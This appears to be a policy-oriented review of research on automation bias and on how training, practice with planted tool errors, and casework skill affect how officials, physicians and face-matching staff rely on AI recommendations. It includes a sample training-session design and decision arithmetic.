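Officials might do better with far more training and a professional's knowledge of the cases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

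The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional medical sources. For 22 of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group was which. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps.

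| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 points for the reasoning score and 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis. Both rows are averages over all six cases, including the three where everyone had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group must have diagnosed about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors correctly, which means they did not copy ChatGPT's errors in most of those cases. Some may never have seen the errors, since only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

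This trial had no untrained group, so it can't show what the 20 hours of AI literacy training did. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented nearly half the damage. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost 8, it made things worse. The results are consistent with all three possibilities. The trial does show that flawed advice can still considerably worsen trained professionals' performance on cases in their own field, which is reason enough not to treat a certificate in AI literacy as a safeguard.

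Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias. That probably explains some of it, but a physician who spotted all three errors could also have scored lower than colleagues who received sound advice, because she had to solve those cases without help. An earlier trial by the same group gives an idea of how much that help matters.

### What the earlier trial adds

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use large language models worked through up to six cases, and 58 finished the study. Half could use a model along with conventional sources, and the rest had only conventional sources. Those with the model scored 71.4 percent on average, compared with 42.6 percent for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case.

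If sound advice also raised scores by 27.5 points per case in the later trial, a physician who lost it in three of six cases would score about 14 points lower on average, which is the whole gap that Qazi and colleagues found. The match may well be a coincidence, since scores with the model differed between the two trials (71.4 percent in the earlier trial and 84.9 percent with sound advice in the later one). Even so, losing sound advice could account for the gap, so nobody can say how much of it came from physicians being misled. A third group with no advice would have helped to settle this. An agency that plants errors in a test for officials can avoid the problem by recording whether they followed each wrong recommendation as well as their overall scores.

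The earlier trial can't measure the effect of training either, because all participants were trained. Its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies at least ten hours of training, and LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, puts it at 20 hours. The 27.5-point difference is the effect of having the tool. The paper's abstract still concludes that the trial underscores "the critical need for AI education", and the university draws a similar lesson. Physicians may need that education, but showing this would require a comparison with untrained physicians.

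In the trial, physicians who had taken the course and used the model still scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so they must have rejected some good advice or failed to get it out of the model. Always following the model would not have been ideal either. LUMS reports that physicians beat it in 31 percent of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and details of context that the AI seems to have missed.

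Comparing this result with an American one does not establish that the training made the difference. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, found that access to a model made no significant difference. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives median scores of 76 percent for physicians with the model, 74 percent for those without it, and 92 percent for the model alone. Physicians without the model scored only 43 percent in Pakistan, so the American physicians had much less to gain. The trials also used different versions of the model. According to the review, Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons why physicians gained so little, including that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test any of these reasons.

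### Knowing more about AI and feeling more certain

Several studies have examined whether people who already know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. Puppart and Aru summarise two with encouraging results. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people with more background knowledge of AI tended to be less prone to both over-reliance and under-reliance. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely than the most familiar ones to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation.

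These are differences between people, and a course may not reproduce them. Someone who knows a lot about AI has often studied a technical subject for years, and that study may have changed how they reason. The figure from Jacobs and colleagues also includes agreement with the AI whether or not the AI was right.

Other evidence points towards overconfidence. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments in which some 500 people worked on logic questions from the American law school admission test. People who used ChatGPT got better results but overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates. Those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated their results more. Most users asked ChatGPT only once per question and accepted the answer.

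Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, summed this up as "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The evidence doesn't establish that lessons cause the overconfidence. People who rate their own AI skills highly may rate themselves highly at everything, including logic questions, and would then be overconfident even without a course. In the Estonian experiment, which did assign a lesson at random, pupils who read it were no more confident in their answers than those who didn't.

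The personnel experiment comes closer to showing the effect. The group that read the warning rated its decisions 4.3 out of 5, and the other group rated its own 3.7, although both had chosen equally well. However, two of the four questions behind that rating asked whether people had considered all the information and checked the dashboard's assessments. The warned group had checked more, so part of its higher rating was accurate. An official who has checked carefully and found no errors will still tend to feel safe, and she may be wrong if she checked the wrong things.

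People may also find it hard to notice when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups said the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they seem to have noticed that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better. Because all the students heard the lecture, it's unclear whether the lecture helped. But trainers shouldn't count on officials to report when a tool has misled them, even straight after a lesson like this one.

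### What lessons have changed, and for whom

The experiments that compared people with and without a lesson or warning had these results:

| Lesson or warning | Who received it | What changed | What did not clearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text on ChatGPT's workings and limits | Estonian pupils | They rejected more right answers | Wrong answers followed, time taken, confidence |
| Warning about system errors | Mostly psychology students | They opened more pages and rated their decisions higher | Number of suitable applicants chosen |
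| Statement of legal responsibility | Mostly psychology students | Nothing measurable | Checking, choices |
| Two-hour workshop with practice | French pupils | They asked more follow-up questions, judged answers better and scored slightly higher | Ability to tell good prompts from poor ones |

None of these people were officials deciding real cases, and the longest delay between lesson and test was two days. The physicians are closer to officials in experience and responsibility, but the trials with them did not test the training. A commissioner can therefore expect a lesson to make officials more suspicious or look at more pages, at least for a short time, but has much less reason to expect better decisions.

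Officials have an advantage over the pupils because they know their own casework. A caseworker who becomes suspicious of a flag can often find out whether it is right, so a warning might help her more than it helped pupils working on difficult puzzles. However, the chatbots in these experiments were mostly versions of GPT-4o, which is well behind the models of late 2026, and general suspicion does more harm when the tool is better.

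A lesson is still worth including if it is short and about the officials' own tool. A general warning to check for AI mistakes doesn't help an enforcement employee decide which flag to doubt or where to look. She could instead be taught that address records can be several months out of date, that she should look for a change of address in the applicant's letters whenever a flag rests mainly on a second adult, and that the flag is usually sound if nothing in the file contradicts the record. No trial here tested a lesson like this on officials, but it at least deals with the failures that the experiments found. The agency would have to rewrite it whenever the tool or its data changed.

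Longer courses take up so much staff time that agencies have reason to demand strong evidence that they work. Having 1,000 officials read a five-minute text takes about 83 working hours. Giving them 20 hours of AI literacy training takes 20,000, roughly a year's work for 12 full-time staff. Before committing to the longer course, an agency could randomly assign some officials to the text and others to the course, then give both groups the same test with planted errors. If the course doesn't produce clearly better decisions, the agency can keep the text and use the saved hours for something else.

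## Practising on cases where the tool is wrong

An official can also learn where a tool fails by making mistakes with it in training. She decides practice cases after seeing the tool's recommendations, some of which are deliberately wrong, and learns the right answer after each case. For example, an enforcement employee opens an investigation because Smart Check flagged a second adult at the address. The trainer shows her the letter in the file about the man moving out. A few cases later, she gets another case with a second adult, and this time she looks for a letter first.

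After enough cases, she has a rough idea of which flags to doubt and what to check. Officials learn this slowly from ordinary casework, because they often don't find out whether a recommendation was right. An employee who dismisses a sound flag on an applicant with hidden savings may never hear of the case again. Officials could also learn about address records from a lecture, so the argument for practice depends on whether they learn more from encountering an error than from hearing about it.

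### Hearing about errors and meeting them

Psychologists in Berlin compared the two in an experiment where engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but had to click on each one to see it.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 23 students that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check. During training, the aid also missed two of the ten faults for about half the students, and an experimenter told these students afterwards how well they had detected the faults. It worked perfectly for the rest. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the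 last.

| | Only warned | Warned and met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The students who had only heard a warning caught up after one real failure. In a benefits office, however, the first real failure affects a claimant, and there may be no sign that anything went wrong. Practising on closed files lets officials make that first mistake without affecting anyone's claim.

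The last row shows how narrow the lesson was. Students who had practised with an aid that missed faults watched the gauges more closely, but they were no more careful with the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Participants checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they checked no more than that group when the aid showed no fault. In a later experiment, 45 people took a test a week after their training. Those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

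An official who practises only on false flags may get no better at noticing undeclared wages in an application the tool failed to flag. The practice cases need to include both false flags and missed ones.

### Checking more and deciding better

These experiments give clearer evidence about checking than about decisions. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, summarise a companion experiment in which 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. They report that people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them. But the 21 percent covers all participants, so it doesn't show whether practice prevented wrong decisions.

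Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) provide better evidence in *Misuse of automation*. They warned 88 students that their diagnostic aid was imperfect. For half of them, its first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave everyone 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Only 2 of the 44 students who had met the early error followed the final, wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. The number of correct diagnoses before it made no significant difference.

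In the longer sessions, students who had met the early error looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others. But 5 of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to recognise the error, and most of these 5 seemed not to have taken them in. Feedback in a course should therefore cover both whether the trainee opened a document and what it means for the decision.

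The early error came at the start of the students' test session, within about two hours of the final one. The result is good evidence that a recent error helps, but weaker evidence that a course taken months ago does. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, was more pessimistic and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Even without preventing the bias completely, training that cut wrong decisions from 9 to 2 would be well worth having in a benefits office.

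### Choosing the practice cases

An error is a good choice for practice if the tool makes it often, officials don't already catch it, and they can learn to recognise similar cases. Trainers may be tempted to choose the most memorable errors instead. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed an algorithm that selects practice cases by those three criteria. The algorithm is based on the assumption that people apply what they learn from a practice case to cases that resemble it, and otherwise decide as they did before.

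1. Take past cases with known answers. For each one, estimate whether the tool or an official working alone is more likely to be right.
2. Estimate which recommendations officials follow now.
3. Treat every past case as a possible practice case, and draw smaller and larger groups of similar cases around it.
4. Drop any group in which the lesson, either "follow the tool" or "decide this yourself", is wrong too often.
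5. For each remaining group, count how many mistakes would disappear if officials applied the lesson to all of it. Choose the practice case whose group has the highest count.
6. Assume that officials have learned this lesson, count again and choose the next case.

Let L(D) be the number of mistakes officials make after a set of lessons D. In each round, the algorithm adds to D the case z and group size γ that minimize L(D ∪ {(z, γ)}).

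In an invented example, an office uses a tool like Smart Check, and its staff follow every flag. If they ignored the flags and decided from the file, they would be right 90 percent of the time. The office uses a group of cases for practice only if at least 75 percent of the flags in that group are wrong.

| Flags like the practice case | Flags | Wrong | Mistakes avoided, round 1 | Mistakes avoided, round 2 |
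|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second adult, address record over three months old | 60 | 48 | 42 | already taught |
| Any second adult | 150 | 60 | 45, but ruled out | ruled out |
| Second adult, applicant moved recently | 50 | 40 | 35 | 7 |
| One large deposit | 40 | 30 | 26 | 26 |

In the first group, staff now make 48 mistakes. They would make 6 if they decided these cases from the file, so the lesson would prevent 42. A lesson about all second adults would prevent 45, but most of those flags are sound, and a trainee would struggle to see why she should doubt them.

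The algorithm therefore chooses old address records for the first practice case. Of the 50 flags on applicants who moved recently, 40 also involve old address records, so adding a lesson on recent moves would prevent only 7 more mistakes. The algorithm chooses a large deposit for the second case instead. A trainer who picked the two most error-prone groups that met the 75 percent rule would have chosen old address records and recent moves, and taught almost the same lesson twice.

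Mozannar and colleagues prove that this step-by-step choice comes reasonably close to the best possible one. If people learn as the model assumes, and each lesson holds for its whole group, then

L(∅) − L(D) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × (L(∅) − L(D*))

where L(∅) is the number of mistakes without training, D* is the best possible set of the same size, and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. The chosen cases therefore remove at least 63 percent of the mistakes that the best set would remove.

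The algorithm requires data on how well officials do without the tool. In simulations with 30 practice cases, learners ended up 6.4 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy when the algorithm had full information. The gap was 6.9 points when it lacked information about their habits in relying on the tool, and 13.5 points when it lacked information about their own ability. The latter was not much better than the 16.7-point gap for learners with no training. An agency should therefore have staff decide some files without the tool before it chooses the practice cases.

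### Experiments with selected cases

The results were less clear-cut for real people than for simulated ones. In the 2021 experiment, 150 online workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and could leave a question to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty of them first practised on nine questions the algorithm had selected. After each question, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, then wrote a rule about when to use the AI.

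This group averaged 58.2 out of 100 on the test, compared with 57.6 for 50 workers who had no practice. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the practice group, because only those without practice could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Only 25 of the 50 workers in the practice group wrote the right rules. Some wrote that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. Workers who wrote the right rules scored 62.8, and the others scored 53.5. Part of this gap may be because more careful workers both wrote better rules and gave better answers. Still, half the group missed the pattern even though the AI's errors were so regular, so trainers shouldn't expect officials to work out the pattern in a real tool by themselves.

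The remaining 50 workers practised on examples selected with LIME, a method for finding which words most influenced an AI's answer. Only 14 of them wrote the right rules, and the group scored 52.9. Mozannar and colleagues say that *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) had also used LIME to choose examples for teaching people about a model, without considering how well the learners would do alone.

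A later version of the training told people the rules. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find groups of cases where people should change how they relied on the AI. A language model described each group by comparing 15 examples from inside it with 5 from outside. The program then searched for cases that didn't fit the description, and the language model revised it. In one example, the first description covered pictures of highways at night in various weather. After comparing these with pictures of busy city streets, the language model specified that the highways were clear and uncongested.

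Trainees answered a case from each group and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the group's description, more examples, and how accurate people and the AI were on such cases. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. This training raised accuracy by 5.2 percent compared with no training in a task of spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) had tried a similar approach, but Mozannar and colleagues point out that they used simulated AI models and made-up descriptions of the models' behaviour.

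The same training had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. Displaying the rules beside the AI's answers, without any training, made performance worse. The researchers had deliberately included subjects in which GPT-3.5 did much better or much worse than average, so there was a pattern to learn. Perhaps participants learned which subjects to doubt but couldn't answer those questions themselves, like the Estonian pupils who rejected wrong answers to maths puzzles.

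Newer chatbots make fewer errors, so their errors are harder to collect and sort into groups. If a chatbot gets 2 answers in 100 wrong, an office has to check about 1,000 answers to find 20 errors, and those 20 may have little in common.

Recent work on language models is some help in designing the practice task. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to judge a model's predictions about whether claims were true. For each claim, participants could open two documents the model had based its prediction on. They named these documents as the most useful source of information, both when the model was right and when it was wrong, but they used them less when the model also gave a written explanation.

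In early trials of the experiment, participants had to say whether each claim was true, and many read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore asked participants instead whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and gave them five minutes per claim. Trainees with unlimited time may likewise solve every case from the file without practising how to judge a recommendation.

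### A two-hour session for a benefits office

The following session is for staff who receive flags from a tool that is wrong in about 20 percent of cases. It uses closed, anonymised files shortened to two pages each.

| Minutes | Activity | Cases | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Introduction to the tool's data and its accuracy on different types of case | None | None |
| 12–66 | Practice with feedback after each case | 18 | 6 |
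| 66–80 | Repeat of cases the trainee got wrong | Varies | Varies |
| 80–110 | Test without feedback | 15 | 4 |
| 110–120 | Answers and discussion | None | None |

The practice part has six planted errors, two of each of three types. In the first type, the tool flags a second adult because of an old address record. In the second, it mistakes a single large deposit for regular income. In the third, it raises no flag although a payslip in the file shows undeclared wages.

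Each wrong recommendation is paired with a similar case where the tool is right. In one of these, the flag is based on an equally old address record, but a recent letter shows that the man still lives there. Mozannar and colleagues similarly used contrasting examples to show people where a lesson stops applying. The other six cases are ordinary, with sound recommendations. A trainee who starts rejecting every flag about a second adult will soon find that some of them are correct.

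Trainees have two minutes to follow or reject each recommendation and name the document they based their decision on. They then spend a minute on feedback, which gives the right answer, the document that settles it, and how often the tool is right in similar cases. The trainer can also see from the named document which trainees reached the right answer for a bad reason. The trainer should tell everyone that the tool is wrong more often in the session than at work, and give its real error rate at work.

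The test uses new files. Two of its errors are of types the trainees have practised and two are of types they haven't, for example a flag based on the savings of somebody with the same name, or on an income limit that changed last month. With 40 officials, there would be 80 decisions on each kind. If an untrained group took the same test, the results might look like this:

| | Untrained | Trained |
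|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, practised types | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, new types | 40% | 45% |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 10% | 12% |

If the types of error practised in training make up two-thirds of the tool's errors at work, trained officials would catch about 62 percent of all its errors. Their accuracy would be about 83 percent, compared with 80 percent for untrained officials.

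The same plan works for a chatbot that drafts letters, with drafts in place of flags. Trainees should have the file open beside each draft, and each planted error should be a single wrong sentence in an otherwise good letter. They would probably need more than two minutes per draft, so the session would have fewer cases.

An office should try the session on a small group first. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 7 found that an attempt to improve people's reliance on AI worked, 5 found that it made things worse, and 6 found no clear effect. The attempts were of many kinds, but their record is poor enough to justify a pilot.

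### How practice can go wrong

Too many planted errors could teach officials to distrust everything. In the invented results above, the whole gain disappears if trained officials reject a little over 15 percent of sound recommendations instead of 10 percent. In the Berlin experiment, even one early wrong diagnosis sharply reduced students' trust, which stayed below that of the group that hadn't seen the error, although the aid then gave 20 correct diagnoses in a row.

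But lower trust doesn't necessarily lead people to reject more good advice. In the 2021 experiment with online workers, the practice cases covered both topics where the AI was reliable and topics where it failed. Those who practised on the algorithm's selection left 55 percent of the test questions to the AI, compared with 49 percent for untrained workers, but they used it too often on questions it got wrong. None of these experiments compared a few planted errors with many, so the sample session's rate of one error in three cases is a guess. The office should lower it if trained officials start to reject more sound recommendations.

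Practice also covers only the errors that the trainer knows about. An official who has learned three ways a tool fails may trust it on everything else. In the 2021 experiment, two of the AI's eleven topics never came up in practice. When trained workers left a question to the AI, they scored 51 on the practised topics and 43 on the others, though there were too few questions to rule out chance. An office can reduce this risk by reviewing past files for new types of error and adding them to the session.

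Officials may need retraining when the tool is updated. Mozannar and colleagues note that when an AI changes, people's understanding of when to rely on it has to change too. In the invented office, 48 of the 60 flags based on old address records were wrong. Suppose the supplier connects the tool to a more current register, and now 6 of 60 such flags are wrong. An official who learned to dismiss these flags would make 54 mistakes. One who learned to look for a letter, and who decides correctly 90 percent of the time, would make 6, as would someone who followed every flag.

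Lessons about what to check are therefore safer than lessons about what to reject, though staff will still spend time on the checks after the errors have gone. Before each update, the agency should run the new version on the closed cases from which it chose the practice files and count the errors in each group again. It can then drop lessons that no longer apply, look for new types of error, and tell staff who took the earlier session what has changed. This requires advance notice of each update and time to test it, which the agency should ask for in its contract with the supplier.

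## Strengthening the official's own judgement

Practice on planted errors works only if trainees can recognise the right answer once they open the file. An enforcement employee who has learned to doubt flags based on old address records still has to read the letter about the man who moved out and decide whether it is genuine, recent enough and about the right address. If she can't, she has a reason to doubt the flag but cannot tell whether it is wrong.

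One argument for spending training time on casework instead of on AI is that an official can reliably reject a wrong recommendation only if she has some independent means of seeing that it is wrong, such as a document, a rule or her own trained eye. The call screeners in Allegheny County had one, because they could still read the county's records when the score they saw was faulty. But the argument justifies a course only if officials lack the skill now, a course can teach it, and they then use it to reject wrong advice without also rejecting much of the good advice.

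Face recognition is a useful test of this because researchers know the right answers and the official has little besides the photographs to go on.

### Passport officers and untrained students

Australian passport officers use face-matching software to check whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name, which would suggest fraud.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this job. They ran real application photographs through the software, which returned eight faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, they replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched.

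| Group | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers had worked there for about eight years on average, and officers in this job check some 60 lists a day. The officers did no better than people who had never done the job. Someone who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50 percent but caught no frauds. Years of service made no difference to accuracy among the officers or the examiners.

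An earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), found similar results without software. Officers comparing photographs with the people in front of them accepted 14 percent of the "fraudulent" photographs, and they too did no better than students.

In the 2015 test, the examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often. They missed the applicant's earlier photograph about as often as everyone else did. Their skill would therefore do more to protect innocent people from false accusations than to catch additional fraudsters.

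Matches were also far more common in the test than at work, where perhaps 1 application in 400 is fraudulent. White and colleagues expect officers to detect a smaller share of matches when matches are that rare.

### Short courses that trainees liked

The usual response to such results is a training course. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses for police, border and passport staff in several countries. All eleven taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, but only two mentioned how often people get such comparisons wrong.

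The researchers tested four of the courses by giving trainees and a comparison group face-matching tests before and after.

| Course | Trainees tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None found |
| Half a day with an instructor | 204 staff of an Australian agency | None found |
| Three days with an instructor | 32 staff of a British police service | Small gain on good photographs, none on casework photographs |

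The half-day course is the most worrying, because its trainees already did this work and 93 percent of them believed the course had made them more accurate. In the three-day course, trainees improved when both photographs were sharp. On pairs like those in their own cases, such as a police photograph and a still from a security camera, they scored 72 percent afterwards, and the comparison group of students scored 71.

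### Teaching people where to look

Most of these courses taught trainees to compare every feature without saying which features mattered most. In an earlier study, Towler and two colleagues had asked facial examiners to rate how similar eleven features looked in pairs of photographs. The researchers then calculated how well each rating predicted whether the two photographs showed the same person. The examiners' ratings of ears and of facial marks, such as scars and freckles, predicted this best. Untrained people relied more on the eyes and the shape of the face.

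Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, turned this into a set of slides that took about six minutes to read. One group learned to compare ears and facial marks. Another read slides that looked just as professional but recommended the mouth and face shape, which had been the examiners' least useful features. The rest read about resolving conflicts. These are the results for 121 people recruited online, on pairs of good photographs:

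| Slides about | Correct before | Correct after | Thought the slides had made them more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| Mouth and face shape | 81% | 74% | 86% |
| Resolving conflicts | 79% | 76% | 31% |

The people who learned about ears became better at telling faces apart, not just more willing to say that two faces differed. Their d′ rose, as it did after the invented Course B. The gain came from pairs showing two different people, which an officer must recognise to catch an impostor. It was weaker when one photograph was blurred, presumably because details such as freckles were not visible.

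The people in the second row got worse, but almost as many of them felt they had improved as in the group that did improve. Feedback forms can therefore mislead anyone who buys courses based on them.

Kramer (2023), in *Face matching and metacognition*, found no improvement from the training promoted in UNSW's own summary, *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021). The study used the same slides with 220 new online participants, including a comparison group. The share of correct answers fell slightly from the first test to the second, and the fall did not differ significantly between people who had read about ears and people who had read about conflicts.

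The slides may still have helped. Measured by d′, the comparison group got worse (from 1.23 to 1.03), while the trained group showed no significant change. Perhaps everyone was getting tired or bored and the slides made up for it. That would be a real benefit compared with no training, but a small one, and it disappears when accuracy is measured as a simple percentage. Kramer also cites an experiment in which the same kind of training helped people match faces partly covered by masks. On balance, the slides probably help a little with clear photographs, which may be enough to justify spending six minutes per person.

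The approach has also worked in another field, including with professionals. *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* describes training that directed people to rare details in fingerprints, which are stronger evidence of identity than common ones. As with faces, the training's success depends on whether the telling details are visible. The finding is relevant to training officials because it suggests that people who already know their work can still learn where to look.

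### Why the examiners did better

The examiners in the passport office could have performed better because of practice, teaching or natural talent. An agency needs to know which in order to decide whether to send its staff on courses or recruit different staff.

Practice alone is the weakest explanation, since the passport officers had plenty of it and had gained nothing measurable. But they seldom learn whether they were right, because a fraudster they miss simply receives a passport. Examiners work beside other specialists, discuss cases and get comments on their decisions. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a 2021 study of security staff who check identity cards, argues that training should include practice with feedback because staff seldom get it on the job. The evidence that feedback improves face matching is mixed, and the 2021 paper on ears cites one study in which it helped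 people and another that casts doubt on its benefit.

Talent matters. The passport staff's scores in the 2015 test ranged from 20 to 85 percent. In Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability to identify faces, took the same test of passport lists. They scored 76 percent without professional training, compared with the examiners' 69 percent, but with seven people in each group the difference could easily be chance. The passport office did not formally select its examiners for ability when White and colleagues tested them, but people who were good at the job may have sought it out or stayed in it.

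Examiners' skill seems to be learned rather than simply a talent. Unlike super-recognisers, who are naturally good at comparing faces, they rely on a slow method that fails without enough time. Super-recognisers did better than students after seeing a pair of faces for two seconds, while examiners did better than students only when they had thirty seconds. In an international test of 20 difficult comparisons, examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on average and super-recognisers 1.1 hours, with about the same accuracy.

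*Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (Hahn, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what the method involves. In the experiment, 27 specialists from US federal agencies saw two faces and a third that was completely covered, and had to decide which of the two it matched. They could uncover one feature at a time, and lost points for each one after the first. Many of their correct answers needed only one or two features. They strongly preferred to uncover ears, but chose another feature when the two visible faces had similar ears. A good course would therefore teach people to look for features that differ between the faces they are comparing, and not just give them a fixed list. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show that the specialists chose better than other people would have.

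Teaching probably accounts for part of the examiners' lead. The slides on ears closed about half the gap between untrained people and examiners, though Kramer's result makes that estimate seem too high. Nobody has properly separated the explanations. To do so, an agency would have to test applicants for examiner posts before any training, randomly assign some of them to the full training and mentoring, and test everyone again a year or two later.

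An agency that can't wait could test its present staff and give the hardest comparisons to those who score well. This costs little, but high scorers can differ in the kinds of errors they make. In the international test, many of the super-recognisers' errors were very confident claims that photographs of two different people showed the same person. Examiners made no errors of that kind. Laboratories that submitted a joint answer did best of all, scoring 97.4 percent compared with 91.0 for individual examiners, so having several people judge a doubtful face may help more than a course or a recruitment drive.

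### Experience and wrong advice

A skilled official may still follow a wrong recommendation. The clearest evidence comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
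|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. Even so, the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong, on the kind of images they read in their jobs. The figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with having no suggestion, so they overstate the harm from wrong suggestions if right ones also helped. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats results from single, simulated reading experiments as signals to test further, which seems right for a study of 27 people.

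A study of tutors shows how easily one can mistake suspicion for expertise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. GPT-4 offered a verdict that was right in 80 percent of cases. These are the results when participants saw the verdict without an explanation:

| | Tutors | Lay people |
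|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong verdicts followed | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Right verdicts rejected | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The tutors were less willing than the other group to accept verdicts, whether right or wrong. From the group averages, d′ comes to about 0.4 for both groups, so the tutors were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The third row on its own is therefore misleading, because it suggests that expertise protected them.

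This is because the tutors were no more accurate than the lay people without AI (first row), so they had no extra skill to use against the AI's mistakes. Everyone had read a short guide to effective praise beforehand, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The tutors were also only 22 on average, so "experienced" may be a generous description. Still, an office could easily make the mistake of assuming that its longest-serving staff are its best safeguard. It should test how well they decide without the tool before relying on them to correct it.

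### When an official should trust her own view

Even real skill leaves an official with a difficult choice when she disagrees with a good tool. Suppose a case has two possible answers, the official is right in a share *a* of cases when working alone, and the tool is wrong in a share *e*. If their mistakes are unrelated, then among the cases where they disagree

share in which the official is right = a·e / (a·e + (1 − a)(1 − e))

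The fraction is the number of cases where the official is right and the tool is wrong, divided by the number of cases where exactly one of them is right.

| Official's accuracy alone | Tool wrong in 20% of cases | Tool wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 11% |
| 80% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 69% | 32% |
| 95% | 83% | 50% |

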